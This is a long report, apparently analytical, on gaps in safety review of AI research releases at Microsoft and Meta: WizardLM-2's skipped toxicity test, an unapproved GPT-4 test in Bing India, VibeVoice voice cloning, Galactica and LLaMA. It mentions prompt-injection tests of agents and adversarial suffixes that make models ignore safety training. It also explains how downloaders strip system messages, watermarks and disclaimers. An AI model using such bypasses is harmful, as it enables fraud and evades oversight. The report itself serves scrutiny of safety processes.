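The internal tests would be more informative, since they included both direct requests for harm and prompt injections. *Fara-1.5* reports that the new models did better than Fara-7B on the direct requests. A language model based on GPT-5.4 judged each attempt, including whether the agent had refused or tried to carry out the harmful action. Automatic judges make large tests affordable, but they can be wrong. According to Microsoft, Microsoft Research's Sociotechnical Alignment Center has found that common ways of using them, and some common red-teaming metrics, can lead to unreliable conclusions about safety. On a different kind of test, a benchmark of task completion, an automatic judge found that Fara-7B completed 73.5% of the tasks, while human annotators working for an outside company put the figure at 62%.

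Microsoft says on its developer page that it "recalibrated" Fara1.5's critical points, where the model stops to ask for approval, so that they still stop transactions and irreversible actions "without blocking routine work". That could be an improvement, because people tend to approve requests without reading them if a program asks too often. But a change in where the model stops should prompt a new and larger test, and the evaluation described in the paper repeats an earlier one that had only 23 tasks.

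The same page presents Fara1.5 as a tool "for builders shipping computer-use agents", while the paper calls it an experimental preview. If developers act on the page's description, other companies might build this research release into their products soon after its publication, without any further review by Microsoft.

### The Phi models, and safeguards outside the weights

Microsoft's Phi models went through a more iterative process. For Phi-3, the 2024 generation, the company used a five-step "break-fix" cycle. The developers assembled examples of safe behavior, trained the model on them, ran standard tests, had a red team attack the model, and identified the remaining weaknesses, which they used to choose the next round of training data. Microsoft reported that harmful output fell by 75% on average.

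This method suits open weights because the improvements are in the model itself. But the 75% reduction is relative, so harmful output could have fallen from 40% of responses to 10%, or from 4% to 1%, and a reviewer would need to know which.

In later tests, a Phi model that accepts speech inferred sensitive traits from people's voices 27% of the time. When the developers added a system message, the rate fell to 0.4%, which looks even better than the earlier result.

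A system message is text that a program places before the user's request to tell the model how to behave. Like an output filter, it isn't part of the weights. People who download the model might delete the message, replace it with one about their own product, or never learn that it mattered. The model would then behave much as it did in the first test. The 0.4% figure is therefore the relevant one for a hosted service, but a reviewer should assume something closer to 27% for open weights.

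The review of MAI-Image-1, one of Microsoft's image generators, shows the same difference. According to Microsoft, the team first tested the model with no filters, and adversarial prompts produced some harmful images. The team then switched on filters for requests and images, tested again, and added detectors for what the filters had missed. Finally, it made the filters stricter for images involving children, accepting that this would block some harmless pictures. MAI-Image-1 is proprietary, so Microsoft can keep those filters in place. If a laboratory released a similar model as open weights, the unfiltered test would be the best guide to what the released model could produce.

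### How many research releases does Microsoft review?

Microsoft reported over 1,300 generative AI cases in 2024 and nearly 2,500 between July 2025 and June 2026. Fara-7B came out during the second period, so it is presumably one of those cases. The Fara1.5 weights came out three weeks after that period ended, so they are not included.

The annual number nearly doubled, but reviews may not have reached a larger share of releases, because Microsoft may have released more generative AI. The simpler form may also have encouraged teams to submit cases that they previously wouldn't have, which would be an improvement in coverage. The totals don't show which explanation is correct. It is also unclear what was counted. The 2026 report variously describes the 2,500 as cases, as releases, and as features or products, so the three Fara1.5 models could count as one case or three.

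None of the published breakdowns counts research separately. Microsoft reports that about 30% of the generative AI cases involved agents. Nearly 30% of the Sensitive Uses cases were systems built for particular customers, and about a fifth of those were for healthcare and the life sciences. The Sensitive Uses program has handled more than 1,900 cases since 2019. The categories are based on what the technology does and who buys it, so a research model with no buyer doesn't show up in them.

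Even a separate count of research cases wouldn't give the coverage rate, which is the share of research releases needing review that actually went through it. Suppose that 100 of the 2,500 cases came from research groups. The rate would be 80% if those groups made 125 releases that needed review, but 5% if they made 2,000.

The total is unpublished and also hard to define. One project may produce a paper, a code repository, a dataset, a demo and several sizes of the same model. Anyone counting would have to decide whether to count these separately and whether to include a paper with no model in a total for AI systems. Outsiders could get a rough total for open-weight models by counting those on a group's Hugging Face page, but they wouldn't know which ones had gone through review.

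Microsoft is in a better position to find out. Its 2026 report mentions existing inventories of its AI models and services, and in 2025 it was connecting its review tool to its model-training systems to record training details automatically. Microsoft could probably compare those records with its list of reviewed cases to at least estimate the share of models reviewed. This would be harder for code and datasets, since a team can publish them without training a model.

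The available evidence from 2024 suggests that coverage was uneven. Microsoft reviewed every Phi release that year, but the weights of WizardLM-2 went out before a required test. That one failure shows that the process didn't catch everything, but not whether such failures were common. Phi and Fara-7B also aren't typical research releases. Phi is a prominent family of models that Microsoft also offers to customers, and the company selected Fara-7B as an example of good practice. A reviewer is much less likely to notice a dataset that a small team posts before a conference.

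### What safety documentation can show

Without figures on how many models go through review, one possible substitute is the safety information that developers publish with their models. *The 2025 AI Agent Index* (2026) examined 30 deployed AI agents and found no information on safety evaluations for most of them. Developers published capability benchmark results for nine, but often without any safety results. Only four had a system card (a published account of a system's tests and safeguards) specific to the agent: ChatGPT Agent, OpenAI Codex, Claude Code and Gemini 2.5 Computer Use.

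Microsoft was among the companies with the most extensive safety reporting, and Fara-7B's documentation is good by the standards of the index. The researchers published safety results alongside the capability results and tested the model's actions in a browser, while few evaluations in the index tested more than the underlying model. The comparison is loose because the index covers deployed agents, many of them commercial products. Research groups tend to publish their methods more, but they may have less time and money for safety tests.

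Documentation is also an unreliable sign of review. The Fara1.5 team ran red-team tests but published no scores, so a missing score doesn't mean that nobody ran the test. A laboratory can also write its own harmful tasks, run them on its own model and publish a high refusal rate without anyone outside the team having looked at the release.

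## What happened when a research team skipped a required test?

In April 2024, researchers at Microsoft published the weights of a language model called WizardLM-2 without running a safety test the company required. They took the model down within hours, but other people already had copies. Microsoft declined to comment to the news site 404 Media, so most of the evidence comes from the team's short apology and one unnamed employee's description of the rules.

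### The release and the removal

The WizardLM team, a Microsoft Research Asia group in Beijing, announced WizardLM-2 in three sizes. The largest, WizardLM-2 8x22B, was a fine-tuned version of Mixtral-8x22B, an open-weight model that the French company Mistral AI had released the week before. The other two had 70 billion and 7 billion parameters. According to the team's own results, which the hosting company Novita AI reproduces, people comparing answers rated the largest model just behind a late-2023 version of GPT-4 and well ahead of the March 2023 original.

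The 8x22B weights certainly went online, since other companies copied them, but the 70B weights may never have been released. LLM Reference's *WizardLM-2 70B*, an entry in a catalogue of models, gives a release date for the 70B model but lists its weights as "Unknown".

Sources disagree about which day the model was released. The Information, the technology publication that broke the story, put both the release and the removal on a Tuesday, according to the opening reprinted in Slashdot's *Microsoft Takes Down AI Model Published by Beijing-Based Researchers*. OctoAI, a company that was hosting a copy of the model within days, wrote that the announcement came on Monday, and the catalogue's date, April 15, was a Monday. Monday is probably right, at least in American time. Beijing is 15 hours ahead of Seattle in April, so anything posted after 9 a.m. on Monday in Seattle went up on Tuesday in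 Beijing.

The team apologized on X on April 16. It said it hadn't released a model for months and was "unfamiliar with the new release process", according to Android Authority's *Microsoft's oops moment* (2024), which reproduces the post. The team said it had "accidentally missed" one required item, toxicity testing, which checks whether a model produces abusive, hateful or obscene text, and was now completing the test quickly. Teiss' *Microsoft pulls WizardLM-2 AI model due to missed toxicity testing* reports that the developers promised to release the model again afterwards.

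By then people had uploaded the model again to GitHub and Hugging Face, according to 404 Media's *Microsoft Deleted Its LLM Because It Didn’t Get a Safety Test*. Someone in the WizardLM channel on Discord, a chat service, posted a link to a list of copies. The removal seems to have increased demand. OctoAI describes Reddit users clamoring for a model they assumed was toxic, and it kept offering its own copy, labeled "experimental", after Microsoft withdrew the original. In October 2025, a year and a half later, Novita AI was still selling access to the 8x22B model as "microsoft/wizardlm-2-8x22b".

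Microsoft doesn't appear to have released the model again. *Tencent hires WizardLM team, a Microsoft AI group with an odd history* (Wiggers, 2025) reports that Can Xu, a senior researcher on the team, announced in May 2025 that he and his colleagues had left for Hunyuan, an AI development group at the Chinese company Tencent. Microsoft had therefore lost the people who had learned most directly from the mistake.

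### Was the model toxic?

OctoAI had an outside company, Vijil, test its copy within days. Vijil sent the model 9,900 prompts and used another model to judge whether each answer was toxic. The prompts came from a public benchmark called RealToxicityPrompts, from a model built to write hostile prompts, and from human red-teamers. In each category, Vijil chose the prompts their authors considered most provocative. It ran the same test on the original Mixtral-8x22B and on Mixtral-8x7B Instruct, an older, smaller model that Mistral had trained to follow instructions.

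| Result | Mixtral-8x22B (original) | Mixtral-8x7B Instruct | WizardLM-2 8x22B |
|---|---|---|---|
| Overall score as published | 89.46 | 92.93 | 98.33 |
| Average of the nine published category scores | 89.46 | 98.49 | 98.33 |
| Toxic answers to 9,900 prompts, calculated from the category scores | about 949 | about 136 | about 112 |
| Passed on insults (1,000 prompts) | 75.6% | 95.4% | 96.5% |
| Passed on adversarial attacks (50 prompts) | 100% | 100% | 96.0% |

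The published overall score for Mixtral-8x7B Instruct seems to be a mistake. The other two models' overall scores are simple averages of their nine category scores, and the same calculation gives 98.49 for Mixtral. So WizardLM-2 was about as clean as Mixtral, a popular model that Mistral had trained to follow instructions, though the published scores make WizardLM-2 look much cleaner.

WizardLM-2 also produced far less toxic language than the model it was built from, which anyone could already download. If toxic language had been the only concern, publishing WizardLM-2 would have added little harm.

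But the test doesn't show that the model was safe to release. The adversarial category, which is the closest to a deliberate attack, had only 50 prompts. WizardLM-2 failed two of them, which is compatible with a true failure rate from about 0.5% to 14%. All three models got a perfect score on the largest category, so nearly 30% of the prompts showed no difference between them. OctoAI and Vijil also had commercial interests, since OctoAI sold access to the model and Vijil sold testing.

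A more serious limitation is that Vijil measured only toxic language. The team had advertised a model that could write code and translate, and a model that avoids toxic language can still write convincing phishing emails in several languages. Vijil also didn't try fine-tuning the model to make it worse. The details of Microsoft's own toxicity test aren't public, so it is unclear whether the model would have passed.

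Nobody at Microsoft could have relied on these results, because they didn't exist when the team uploaded the weights. If the model was fairly harmless, that was because of how the team had trained it, not because of the company's process.

### Who had to approve it?

An employee familiar with the process told The Information that Microsoft's Deployment Safety Board had to approve any AI model before publication. The employee said the board tested whether models could perform harmful tasks, such as creating violent or disturbing content. By this account, a research team needed the board's approval to release even the smallest model.

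Microsoft itself describes the board's role more narrowly, saying it reviews only models above the capability thresholds agreed with OpenAI. The two companies set up the board's processes in 2021 and used them for several frontier models, including GPT-4, according to a policy document that Microsoft (2023) prepared for the UK's AI Safety Summit. Teams from both companies documented for the board how they had identified, measured and managed the risks. Microsoft then separately reviewed the safety of the model as part of a product.

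Both descriptions might be accurate. Microsoft wrote in 2023 that it expected the board's process to evolve, and it could have extended the requirement to every model over the following six months. The employee may also have used the board's name loosely for the whole release process. The difference might not matter for WizardLM-2 8x22B. The board had reviewed GPT-4, and the team claimed to have beaten the first public version of GPT-4, so the model might have reached a threshold anyway, though human preferences are a rough guide to capability and the thresholds aren't public. The difference would matter a great deal for a small speech model, which would need the board's review only under the employee's version of the rule.

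Later accounts of the board are about products. Under Microsoft's 2026 framework, executives make the final decision on frontier models, so it is unclear what role, if any, the board still has in approving research models.

### Why did the upload go through?

Microsoft probably had a rule, since the team called toxicity testing required and The Information's source separately described a requirement that covered every published model.

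More likely, the team didn't know about the rule, which is roughly the explanation it gave. The release process had changed since the team's previous model. Microsoft's 2023 document also shows that the company was still revising its procedures. For example, it was putting in place a process for consistent red teaming of high-risk generative products and building up a pool of outside testers for new foundation models. A research group that published every few months could easily have missed a change.

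However, the team wrote that it had missed *an item* in the process, which suggests that it knew about the process and had completed other parts of it. If so, people outside the team may have known that the release was coming. For instance, someone might have checked the licence or the announcement without any reason to ask about toxicity. It isn't public whether the safety reviewers knew about the release.

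The team might also have skipped the test deliberately to save time, but an accident is more likely. There is no direct evidence that it skipped the test on purpose, and it admitted the mistake publicly within about a day, although a team in this position would probably call it an accident either way. The team did have a reason to hurry, because Mistral had published the original model the week before and released its own instruction-following version later in the same week as WizardLM-2. Unless the team had early access to the original model, it trained, evaluated and announced its largest model in about a week at most, and even a short review would have used up much of its lead over Mistral's version.

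None of these explanations is sufficient by itself, because a team can forget or skip a test and still be unable to publish. Nothing stopped this upload, which seems to have gone through an account that Microsoft controlled. Teiss reports that the model's removal left a gap in Microsoft's official collections, and Novita AI sells the model under a name that has the form of a Hugging Face address in Microsoft's account. If Microsoft did control the account, it could have set up a release gate, which requires a recorded approval before anyone can publish.

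The speed of the removal supports this explanation. According to The Information, the company realized within hours that the model hadn't been adequately tested. It isn't known who noticed, and it may have been the researchers. But anyone who could discover the missing test that quickly could probably have discovered it the day before, if something had prompted them to check.

The rules covered the release, at least as both the team and the employee understood them. But the formal power to stop it had no effect when the team published the model. Reviewers probably did not know about the model, although one might have known and assumed that the test was under way.

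### The test of Bing in India

One reported case suggests that checks are also skipped outside research groups, which publish quickly and informally. It involved Bing, Microsoft's search engine, and a model that the joint board was supposed to review.

The allegation became widely known in June 2024 through a New York Times report, which the NZ Herald republished. Daniel Kokotajlo, a former governance researcher at OpenAI, said that in 2022 Microsoft had quietly begun testing a new version of Bing in India. Some OpenAI employees believed it contained the then-unreleased GPT-4. Kokotajlo said he had been told that Microsoft didn't have the board's approval. He said the board learned of the test from reports that Bing was behaving strangely toward users, and then did nothing to stop a wider launch.

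Microsoft denied this. Its spokesman Frank Shaw said that the tests in India hadn't used GPT-4 or any other OpenAI model. He said that Microsoft first released technology based on GPT-4 in early 2023, after a predecessor of the board had reviewed and approved it. The accounts may differ partly because there was more than one test. Microsoft told Semafor in February 2023 that it had been trying out a chat feature in India since late 2020, using earlier models, so a statement could be true of those trials and wrong about a later one.

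The evidence against the denial has grown since then. *The Fall and Rise of Sam Altman*, a summary of a book excerpt by the Wall Street Journal reporter Keach Hagey, also describes a test of GPT-4 in India without the joint committee's approval, and says that OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, failed to tell his board about it. In April 2026 The New Yorker reported that an OpenAI employee had asked a director, Tasha McCauley, whether she knew about "the breach" in India. *OpenAI #16*, by the blogger thezvi, quotes the passage, in which Jacob Hilton, then a researcher at OpenAI, says the episode "just was kind of completely ignored". A month later Rosie Campbell, a former OpenAI employee, testified in Elon Musk's lawsuit against the company that Microsoft had deployed a version of GPT-4 through Bing in India before the board had evaluated it, according to TechCrunch's *Elon Musk’s lawsuit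 is putting OpenAI’s safety record under the microscope*.

Madhyamam's *India was first GPT-4 test market without users knowing, report claims* (2026) states that Microsoft confirmed the use of GPT-4 after The New Yorker's investigation appeared, but it doesn't quote the confirmation. The test probably happened roughly as Kokotajlo described, but these accounts aren't entirely independent. Several rely on people who worked at OpenAI at the time and may have heard the story from each other.

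If this did happen, a product team skipped a check even though its launch was easier to notice than an upload, since Bing ran on Microsoft's servers, served real users and used another company's model. According to Madhyamam, OpenAI had reportedly advised against the test. If so, some people knew about the test in advance and objected, and the problem was mainly that they lacked the power to stop it. The WizardLM team, by contrast, seems to have met no objection before it published.

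WizardLM-2 came down within hours, whereas Kokotajlo says the board let the Bing rollout continue even though Microsoft could have stopped it at any time. Campbell testified that the model itself did not present a huge risk, but that the precedent worried her. She wanted OpenAI to have safety processes that people followed reliably before the technology became more powerful.

Two cases cannot show whether research teams skip checks more often than product teams do. Even a longer list of known cases would be misleading, because outsiders can see some failures much more easily than others. Anyone browsing Hugging Face could notice that WizardLM-2 had disappeared, and the team explained why by the next day. The test in India took place in 2022, inside a search engine whose users could not tell which model was answering them. The missing approval became widely known only about two years later,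 after a former employee spoke about it.

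## Why were some research releases withdrawn although no skipped check was reported?

The WizardLM team admitted that it had missed a required test, but companies have also withdrawn research releases without anyone reporting a missed step. In 2025, Microsoft researchers published VibeVoice, a speech model that can imitate a voice from a recording. The company removed most of it within two weeks because of how people were using it. The researchers had warned of impersonation and fraud, but most of the safeguards they listed can't work once people run the model themselves. Meta had earlier closed the demo of Galactica, a science model, when the model wrote convincing nonsense. It had also lost control of LLaMA's weights after sharing them only with approved researchers.

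### VibeVoice's release and removal

VibeVoice turns a script into a spoken conversation, such as a podcast, that can last up to 90 minutes and have up to four speakers. Users provide the script and a voice sample for each speaker, according to The Decoder's *Microsoft's VibeVoice is a new AI podcast model*. *VibeVoice Technical Report* (Peng, Yu and colleagues, 2025) explains how the software works. It converts each voice sample into a compact set of numbers. A language model takes these numbers and the script as input, a smaller network uses the model's output to generate compressed audio, and a decoder turns that audio into sound.

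VibeVoice's main technical advance is its compression. It represents each second of sound with 7.5 frames, so 90 minutes takes 40,500 frames. The script adds roughly half as many text tokens, and the total fits within the 65,536 tokens the language model can handle at once.

In zero-shot cloning, the model copies a speaker's voice from a sample, without being trained on that speaker. *V.O.I.C.E (Voice, Ownership, Identity, Control, Expression)* (2026), a study of the risks of synthetic voices, links this to more sophisticated phone fraud, in which attackers pose as someone the victim trusts and get large payments authorized.

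Microsoft released the model on August 25, 2025. Volunteers later set up their own version of the project, and brenth82's copy of *VibeVoice* preserves their log. According to the log, the larger model's weights were released on August 26, and the volunteers made their backup on September 4, after Microsoft had removed the code and the models. Microsoft restored the repository the next day, without the code. It explained in a notice that it had found people using the tool in ways "inconsistent with the stated intent".

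The notice has had two versions. In the first, preserved in ivanrdg's December 2025 copy of *VibeVoice*, Microsoft kept the repository disabled "until we are confident that out-of-scope use is no longer possible". Microsoft could never meet that condition, because other people already had the files. The current version, in Microsoft's *VibeVoice* (2025), is still dated September 5 but says only that the company has "removed the VibeVoice-TTS code". This is more accurate, especially since Microsoft had begun using the repository for other speech models, but it omits the earlier condition for reopening the repository.

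Microsoft hasn't said what people did with the model. The notice mentions "instances" of misuse, while *VibeVoice-TTS*, a copy of the project's documentation, gives "widespread misuse" as the reason for disabling the installation instructions. Voice impersonation is the most likely explanation, but the stated intent was research, so a company narrating advertisements with VibeVoice would also have gone against it.

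The withdrawal was only partial. Microsoft's Hugging Face page for the smaller model, *VibeVoice-1.5B*, offered the weights in August 2026. The volunteers' log suggests that Microsoft had taken down both models, so it presumably put this one back.

| Model | Longest output | Whose voice it can use | Status in 2026 |
|---|---|---|---|
| VibeVoice-Large (7B) | About 45 minutes | Anyone's, from a sample | Disabled by Microsoft; copies available elsewhere |
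| VibeVoice-1.5B | About 90 minutes | Anyone's, from a sample | Weights available from Microsoft, but not the code |
| VibeVoice-Realtime-0.5B | About 10 minutes | Voices supplied by Microsoft | Available |

Disabling the larger model removed the better voice imitator, at least for long recordings. In the researchers' test on conversations, it scored 0.692 for similarity to the original voice, compared with 0.548 for the smaller model. But a fraudster may need only a few sentences, and on short English clips the smaller model scored 0.689, ahead of three of the five rival models. Anyone can still download the smaller model's weights from Microsoft and run them with the volunteers' code. The day after Microsoft's notice, the volunteers announced that they would soon add fine-tuning code, which would make the unofficial version more flexible than the one Microsoft had withdrawn.

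### Could the safeguards have worked?

The larger model's original model card survives in *VibeVoice*, a re-upload on Hugging Face. The card lists three measures against misuse: an audible disclaimer in every audio file, an inaudible watermark, and a log of users' requests.

The disclaimer is a spoken sentence such as "This segment was generated by AI". It would help if someone shared a recording without thinking to label it. But a fraudster could cut the sentence out with any audio editor, or stop the software from adding it. The disclaimer probably wasn't part of the model. Peng and colleagues describe each step from script to sound without mentioning a disclaimer or a watermark. Developers usually teach a model this sort of behavior in further training after the initial stage, and according to the documentation, this model had none.

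The watermark is harder to notice and so harder to cut out, but a user who runs the code can skip the step that adds it. Distorting the sound or passing it through another AI model can also damage the watermark afterwards. Even an intact watermark helps only if someone checks for it. The card says that third parties can use the watermark to verify where a recording came from, and refers them to the team's email address. That might work for a journalist who has a day to check a suspicious file, but it doesn't help an employee whose supposed boss is on the phone asking for an urgent transfer.

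The logging is the strangest of the three. When people run the model on their own computers, Microsoft doesn't receive their requests unless the software secretly reports them. Logging could work for the online demo, but the card describes the logs as hashed, so the system stores a fingerprint of each request instead of the text. With an ordinary hash, identical requests have identical fingerprints, but changing one word produces a completely different fingerprint. The team could have spotted a script that someone submitted 500 times, but not 500 versions of the same scam with different names. The team also promised in the card to publish statistics every quarter, but the model was available for less than two weeks.

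All three measures make more sense for a hosted service than for a download. Perhaps the team wrote the card with the demo in mind, or adapted one from another project. The card also forbids using the model "to generate any text transcript", an odd rule for a model that produces speech. A reviewer could have found the problem without running the model, by asking which safeguards would still work after someone downloaded it.

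### What "research use only" terms can do

The card limits VibeVoice to research. It prohibits cloning a real person's voice without explicit, recorded consent, passing off synthetic audio as genuine, and live deepfakes on phone or video calls. But the software cannot check consent, and the card also refers to the MIT licence, which allows commercial use. Microsoft might argue that its restrictions are binding because the card describes the forbidden uses as not "licensed", but a user could cite the MIT licence to argue that they are not.

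Clearer terms wouldn't have stopped a criminal, because someone willing to risk prison for fraud is unlikely to follow the terms in a model card. The terms have more effect on law-abiding companies, whose lawyers read them. A research-only condition may therefore stop a publisher from making audiobooks but do almost nothing to prevent fake ransom calls.

Research-only terms are still useful to developers who would otherwise assume that Microsoft had tested a model thoroughly and that it was ready for customers. The terms may also give a hosting site grounds to remove a copy. But reviewers may treat "for research" as a reason to look less closely, even though the label doesn't change what the file can do.

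Microsoft combined the same kinds of terms in July 2026, when it released Mage-Flow, a family of small models that generate and edit images. The project's page, Microsoft's *Mage*, describes the models as "for research purposes only", but the licence is again MIT. According to the page, the team considered responsible AI during data selection, training and evaluation. The page also makes users responsible for adding safeguards such as content moderation before any wider use, which someone who wants to make fake photographs of a neighbor has no reason to do.

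Microsoft later removed at least one of these models from Hugging Face, according to *Mage-Flow* by M-vdBerg, who had downloaded a copy around July 30 and uploaded it again. M-vdBerg doesn't say why Microsoft removed it. The reason could have been a safety problem, a licensing dispute or a technical fault, so the case is weak evidence about review. The copy is still available, and M-vdBerg states that re-hosting it involved no safety review.

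### Did anyone review VibeVoice before its release?

The technical report, the model card and the notice don't mention a review by anyone outside the team. One may still have happened, since researchers rarely describe internal approvals in their papers.

Some signs suggest that the team knew the company's rules. Microsoft's Responsible AI Standard requires labels on synthetic audio that could pass for real, and according to the model card, the team would include both a disclaimer and a watermark. The card also has sections on intended uses, forbidden uses and risks, which look like answers to a form. Some kind of review is therefore more likely than none, though a careful team could have written the same card by copying earlier ones.

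If reviewers did approve the release, the weak point was probably the testing. The researchers clearly knew about the danger, because they warn in their report that people could use realistic speech for "impersonation, fraud, or spreading disinformation". They ask users to check their content and avoid misleading anyone, but they report no test of how easily someone could misuse the release in these ways.

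The team measured one of the abilities that matter most for fraud, which is how closely the generated voice matches the sample. It used software to score the similarity and treated a higher score as a sign of quality. A security reviewer would read the same score as a measure of how well the model impersonates people.

The researchers also had 24 people listen to about six hours of audio each to compare the realism and appeal of six models. With a fraction of that effort, the researchers could have cloned the voices of a few consenting colleagues, played short messages over the phone to people who knew those colleagues, and counted how many were fooled. They could also have tried the clones on a system that identifies customers by voice. Both tests should use the model without its disclaimer and watermark.

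A bad test result might not have stopped VibeVoice's release. The Decoder notes that Resemble AI's Chatterbox, another open-source model, could already produce expressive voices on an ordinary computer, so a reviewer could reasonably have decided that VibeVoice added little to what fraudsters already had. A test would also have shown only what the model could do, not how many people would misuse it, and the amount of misuse may be what surprised Microsoft.

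Microsoft removed the voice model after ten days because of misuse, and some misuse was easy to predict. If the company would withdraw one over a moderate amount of impersonation, its reviewers should have estimated how much impersonation to expect before the upload, when refusing the release would still have prevented it.

### The more restricted model of December 2025

In December 2025, Microsoft released VibeVoice-Realtime-0.5B, which starts speaking about 300 milliseconds after it receives text. A model this fast could be more useful for phone fraud, because a caller has to answer questions without long pauses.

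This time, the team restricted users to ready-made voices, supplied in the numerical form that the model reads, to reduce the risk of deepfakes and make the model respond faster. Users could not provide a recording, and anyone who wanted a different voice had to contact the team. Within two weeks, Microsoft had added experimental voices in nine languages and 11 English voice styles.

Leaving a component out of the download is a much better safeguard for open weights than a watermark, because users can't simply switch on a component they don't have. It also means that a user who wants a new voice has to go through a person, who can at least ask about consent.

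A skilled user might still get around this safeguard by working out how to create compatible voice files or by fine-tuning the real-time model on someone's recordings. The older VibeVoice models include an encoder that converts recordings into numbers, and if the real-time model uses the same format, someone might be able to use that encoder with it. The smaller of the older models was still on Microsoft's page in 2026. A reviewer assessing the real-time model would need to test it alongside everything the team had already published.

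### Galactica: a demo that wrote convincing nonsense

Meta's Galactica, a language model trained on scientific papers, textbooks and reference works, failed in a more familiar way. Meta opened a public demo in mid-November 2022, two weeks before OpenAI launched ChatGPT. On the website, Meta advertised that the model could summarize papers, write encyclopedia articles and solve mathematical problems.

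Visitors soon found that Meta's Galactica model made things up, including a wiki article about the history of bears in space, as MIT Technology Review reported. Michael Black, a director at the Max Planck Institute for Intelligent Systems, tried it on subjects he knew and got answers that were wrong or biased but sounded authoritative. He considered the model dangerous because convincing fake science could end up in real papers. Meta closed the demo after about three days.

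The researchers had seen signs of the problem. In *Galactica* (2022), Taylor, Kardas and colleagues tested the model for stereotypes, toxic language and truthfulness. It did better than comparable models on the truthfulness test but still scored low. It also often named the wrong paper when asked for a citation. The demo carried warnings that the model could make things up.

Meta could have run a simple, more suitable test by asking scientists from ten fields to request articles on their own subjects and check every claim and reference. They would probably have found the problem in an afternoon, and Meta could then have described the demo more modestly or limited it to tasks the model did well.

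Ross Taylor, the paper's first author, largely agreed when he discussed the launch a year later on X. He wrote that the team had been overstretched and had released, without checks, a demo of a base model, which lacks the further training that makes a model follow instructions. He also said the team had wanted to learn what scientific questions people would ask. That is a good reason to run a demo, but the team could have learned the same thing by inviting a few hundred scientists to try it.

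Meta's chief AI scientist at the time, Yann LeCun, was less apologetic. He had compared Galactica to driver assistance, which helps a driver but doesn't replace one. When the demo closed, he complained that people could no longer have fun by casually misusing it, and asked the critics whether they were happy. He had a point about the scale of the harm, since the best-known examples came from people deliberately looking for failures, and three days of silly articles probably did little damage. ChatGPT became enormously popular even though it also invented facts and references.

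The defence is weaker on how Meta presented the model. Driver assistance is useful because the driver can see the road, but a student who asks for a summary of an unfamiliar subject often can't tell which parts are false.

Meta left Galactica's weights available to researchers after closing the demo. This was reasonable if the main concern was that ordinary visitors would mistake nonsense for science, since people able to run a large model were more likely to know its limits. It would have been a poor decision if the concern had been people deliberately producing fake papers in bulk, because Meta could still control the demo but not the weights.

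### LLaMA: weights for approved researchers only

Three months later, in February 2023, Meta announced LLaMA, a family of language models with 7 to 65 billion parameters, and tried to control who could have the weights. Researchers at universities, public bodies, civil society groups and company laboratories could apply for access, and Meta decided case by case. The licence allowed only noncommercial research. About a week after the announcement, someone posted a download link on the forum 4chan, and the weights spread from there.

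Meta's published tests covered toxic language, social bias and truthfulness. In *LLaMA* (2023), Touvron, Lavril and colleagues found that toxicity tended to increase with model size. These results are useful, but they don't help predict what would happen if the weights became public.

A leak was easy to foresee. Suppose Meta approved 1,000 people and each had a 0.5% chance of leaking the weights, through carelessness or on purpose. The chance that nobody leaked them would be 0.995¹⁰⁰⁰, or about 0.7%. The real numbers may have been different, but files shared with so many people rarely stay private. Sharing the weights this widely amounted to publishing them, so the reviewers should have judged LLaMA as a public release.

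Meta said afterwards that some people had tried to get around the approval process, but that its approach still balanced responsibility and openness. US senators Richard Blumenthal and Josh Hawley disagreed, and in June 2023 they wrote to Meta's chief executive, Mark Zuckerberg, to ask how the company had assessed the risks before the release and to warn of spam, fraud and harassment.

The clearest early effect was that many more people could build on the model. Within weeks, a group at Stanford turned the smallest version into a chatbot called Alpaca for less than $600. The leak helped researchers with small budgets, and also anyone who wanted a chatbot without safety training. The harm from the leak is much harder to measure, because a scam email doesn't show which model generated it, and other models could have generated the same email.

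### The case for releasing anyway

Researchers who favor open release have a strong argument in LLaMA. Outsiders can test a downloaded model in ways that a hosted service doesn't allow, and some of what they learn makes other systems safer. In *Universal and Transferable Adversarial Attacks on Aligned Language Models* (2023), for example, Zou, Wang and colleagues used chatbots derived from LLaMA to find strings of text that make a model ignore its safety training. Many of the strings also worked on commercial chatbots. An attacker could have used the same method, but these researchers published their results, so the companies learned about a weakness they needed to fix.

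The benefits of wider access to LLaMA, a text model of modest ability, probably outweighed the harm. Thousands of people could study and change the model, and there is little evidence of serious damage. This outcome doesn't justify Meta's review, since a poorly assessed release can still turn out well. It is also weak evidence about much more capable models, or models with one especially dangerous use.

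VibeVoice is harder to judge. Peng and colleagues point out that most earlier work on long conversations was closed or unreliable, so an open model gave other researchers something new to work with. But the risk of voice cloning falls mostly on people who never chose to use the model.

The team could also have kept much of the benefit without letting users supply any voice they liked. The paper describes the new compression method in detail, and the real-time model was released with a fixed set of voices. In the team's own comparison, listeners rated Google's Gemini speech model almost as highly as VibeVoice, although Gemini's model offered no option to copy a voice from a sample. A fixed set of voices would have made some experiments harder, such as studying how well a model preserves an accent across languages, but researchers could have asked the team for a custom voice, as Microsoft required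 three months later.

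## What happens to review when a company reorganizes?

The WizardLM team missed its test after Microsoft had changed the release process. Reorganizations often bring such changes, and since 2022 Meta, Google and Microsoft have all moved research groups or responsible AI staff. They seldom explained who would review research releases afterwards. No public evidence links a harmful research release to any of these moves. Galactica and LLaMA came out within a year of two reorganizations at Meta, but the timing is the only evidence of a connection.

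### How a move can break review

Suppose the laboratory with the hypothetical voice model moves from the research arm into a product division, but its release form still names the old research director, who left in spring, as the approver. If a release requires an explicit approval, the researchers complain within days and someone corrects the form. If a release goes ahead whenever nobody objects within a week, her silence is taken for approval and the mistake could last for years.

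The laboratory also keeps its Hugging Face account, and the same people can still upload to it after their manager changes. The old division's reviewer stops following the laboratory once it leaves. The new division's reviewer is used to launches with a date and a marketing plan, and may not know that the laboratory publishes model weights.

A model's new use can also go unreviewed when the product division adopts it. For example, reviewers may have approved the model as a demo for a few hundred researchers, but it will now answer customers' phone calls. The researchers assume the product will get its own review, while the product managers see the earlier approval and assume the model has already been reviewed.

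Some review rules survive a reorganization better than others. Meta's frontier framework gives the decision to two job titles, so it still works when the people change, as long as the titles exist. Microsoft's 2022 Standard lets each division choose its ordinary reviewers, so a team that moves should get new ones automatically, but they may have little experience of research. A move can also improve review, for instance if a laboratory with no outside review joins a division that reviews everything.

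### Meta's research and responsible-AI teams

Until 2022, FAIR and a team called Responsible AI belonged to the same division, Meta AI. Meta then moved its AI teams into the departments that develop its main products, because the single division had made it hard to turn machine learning into marketable applications, according to *Meta Decentralizes AI Effort*. Before the split, the two teams had managers in common who could have asked Responsible AI to review FAIR's releases, though this doesn't prove that it did so. Afterward, such a request might have had to cross departments.

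In September 2022, Meta disbanded its Responsible Innovation team of about two dozen people, including engineers and ethics experts. Meta said that it would reassign most of them and that it remained committed to the team's objectives (Fortune, 2022).

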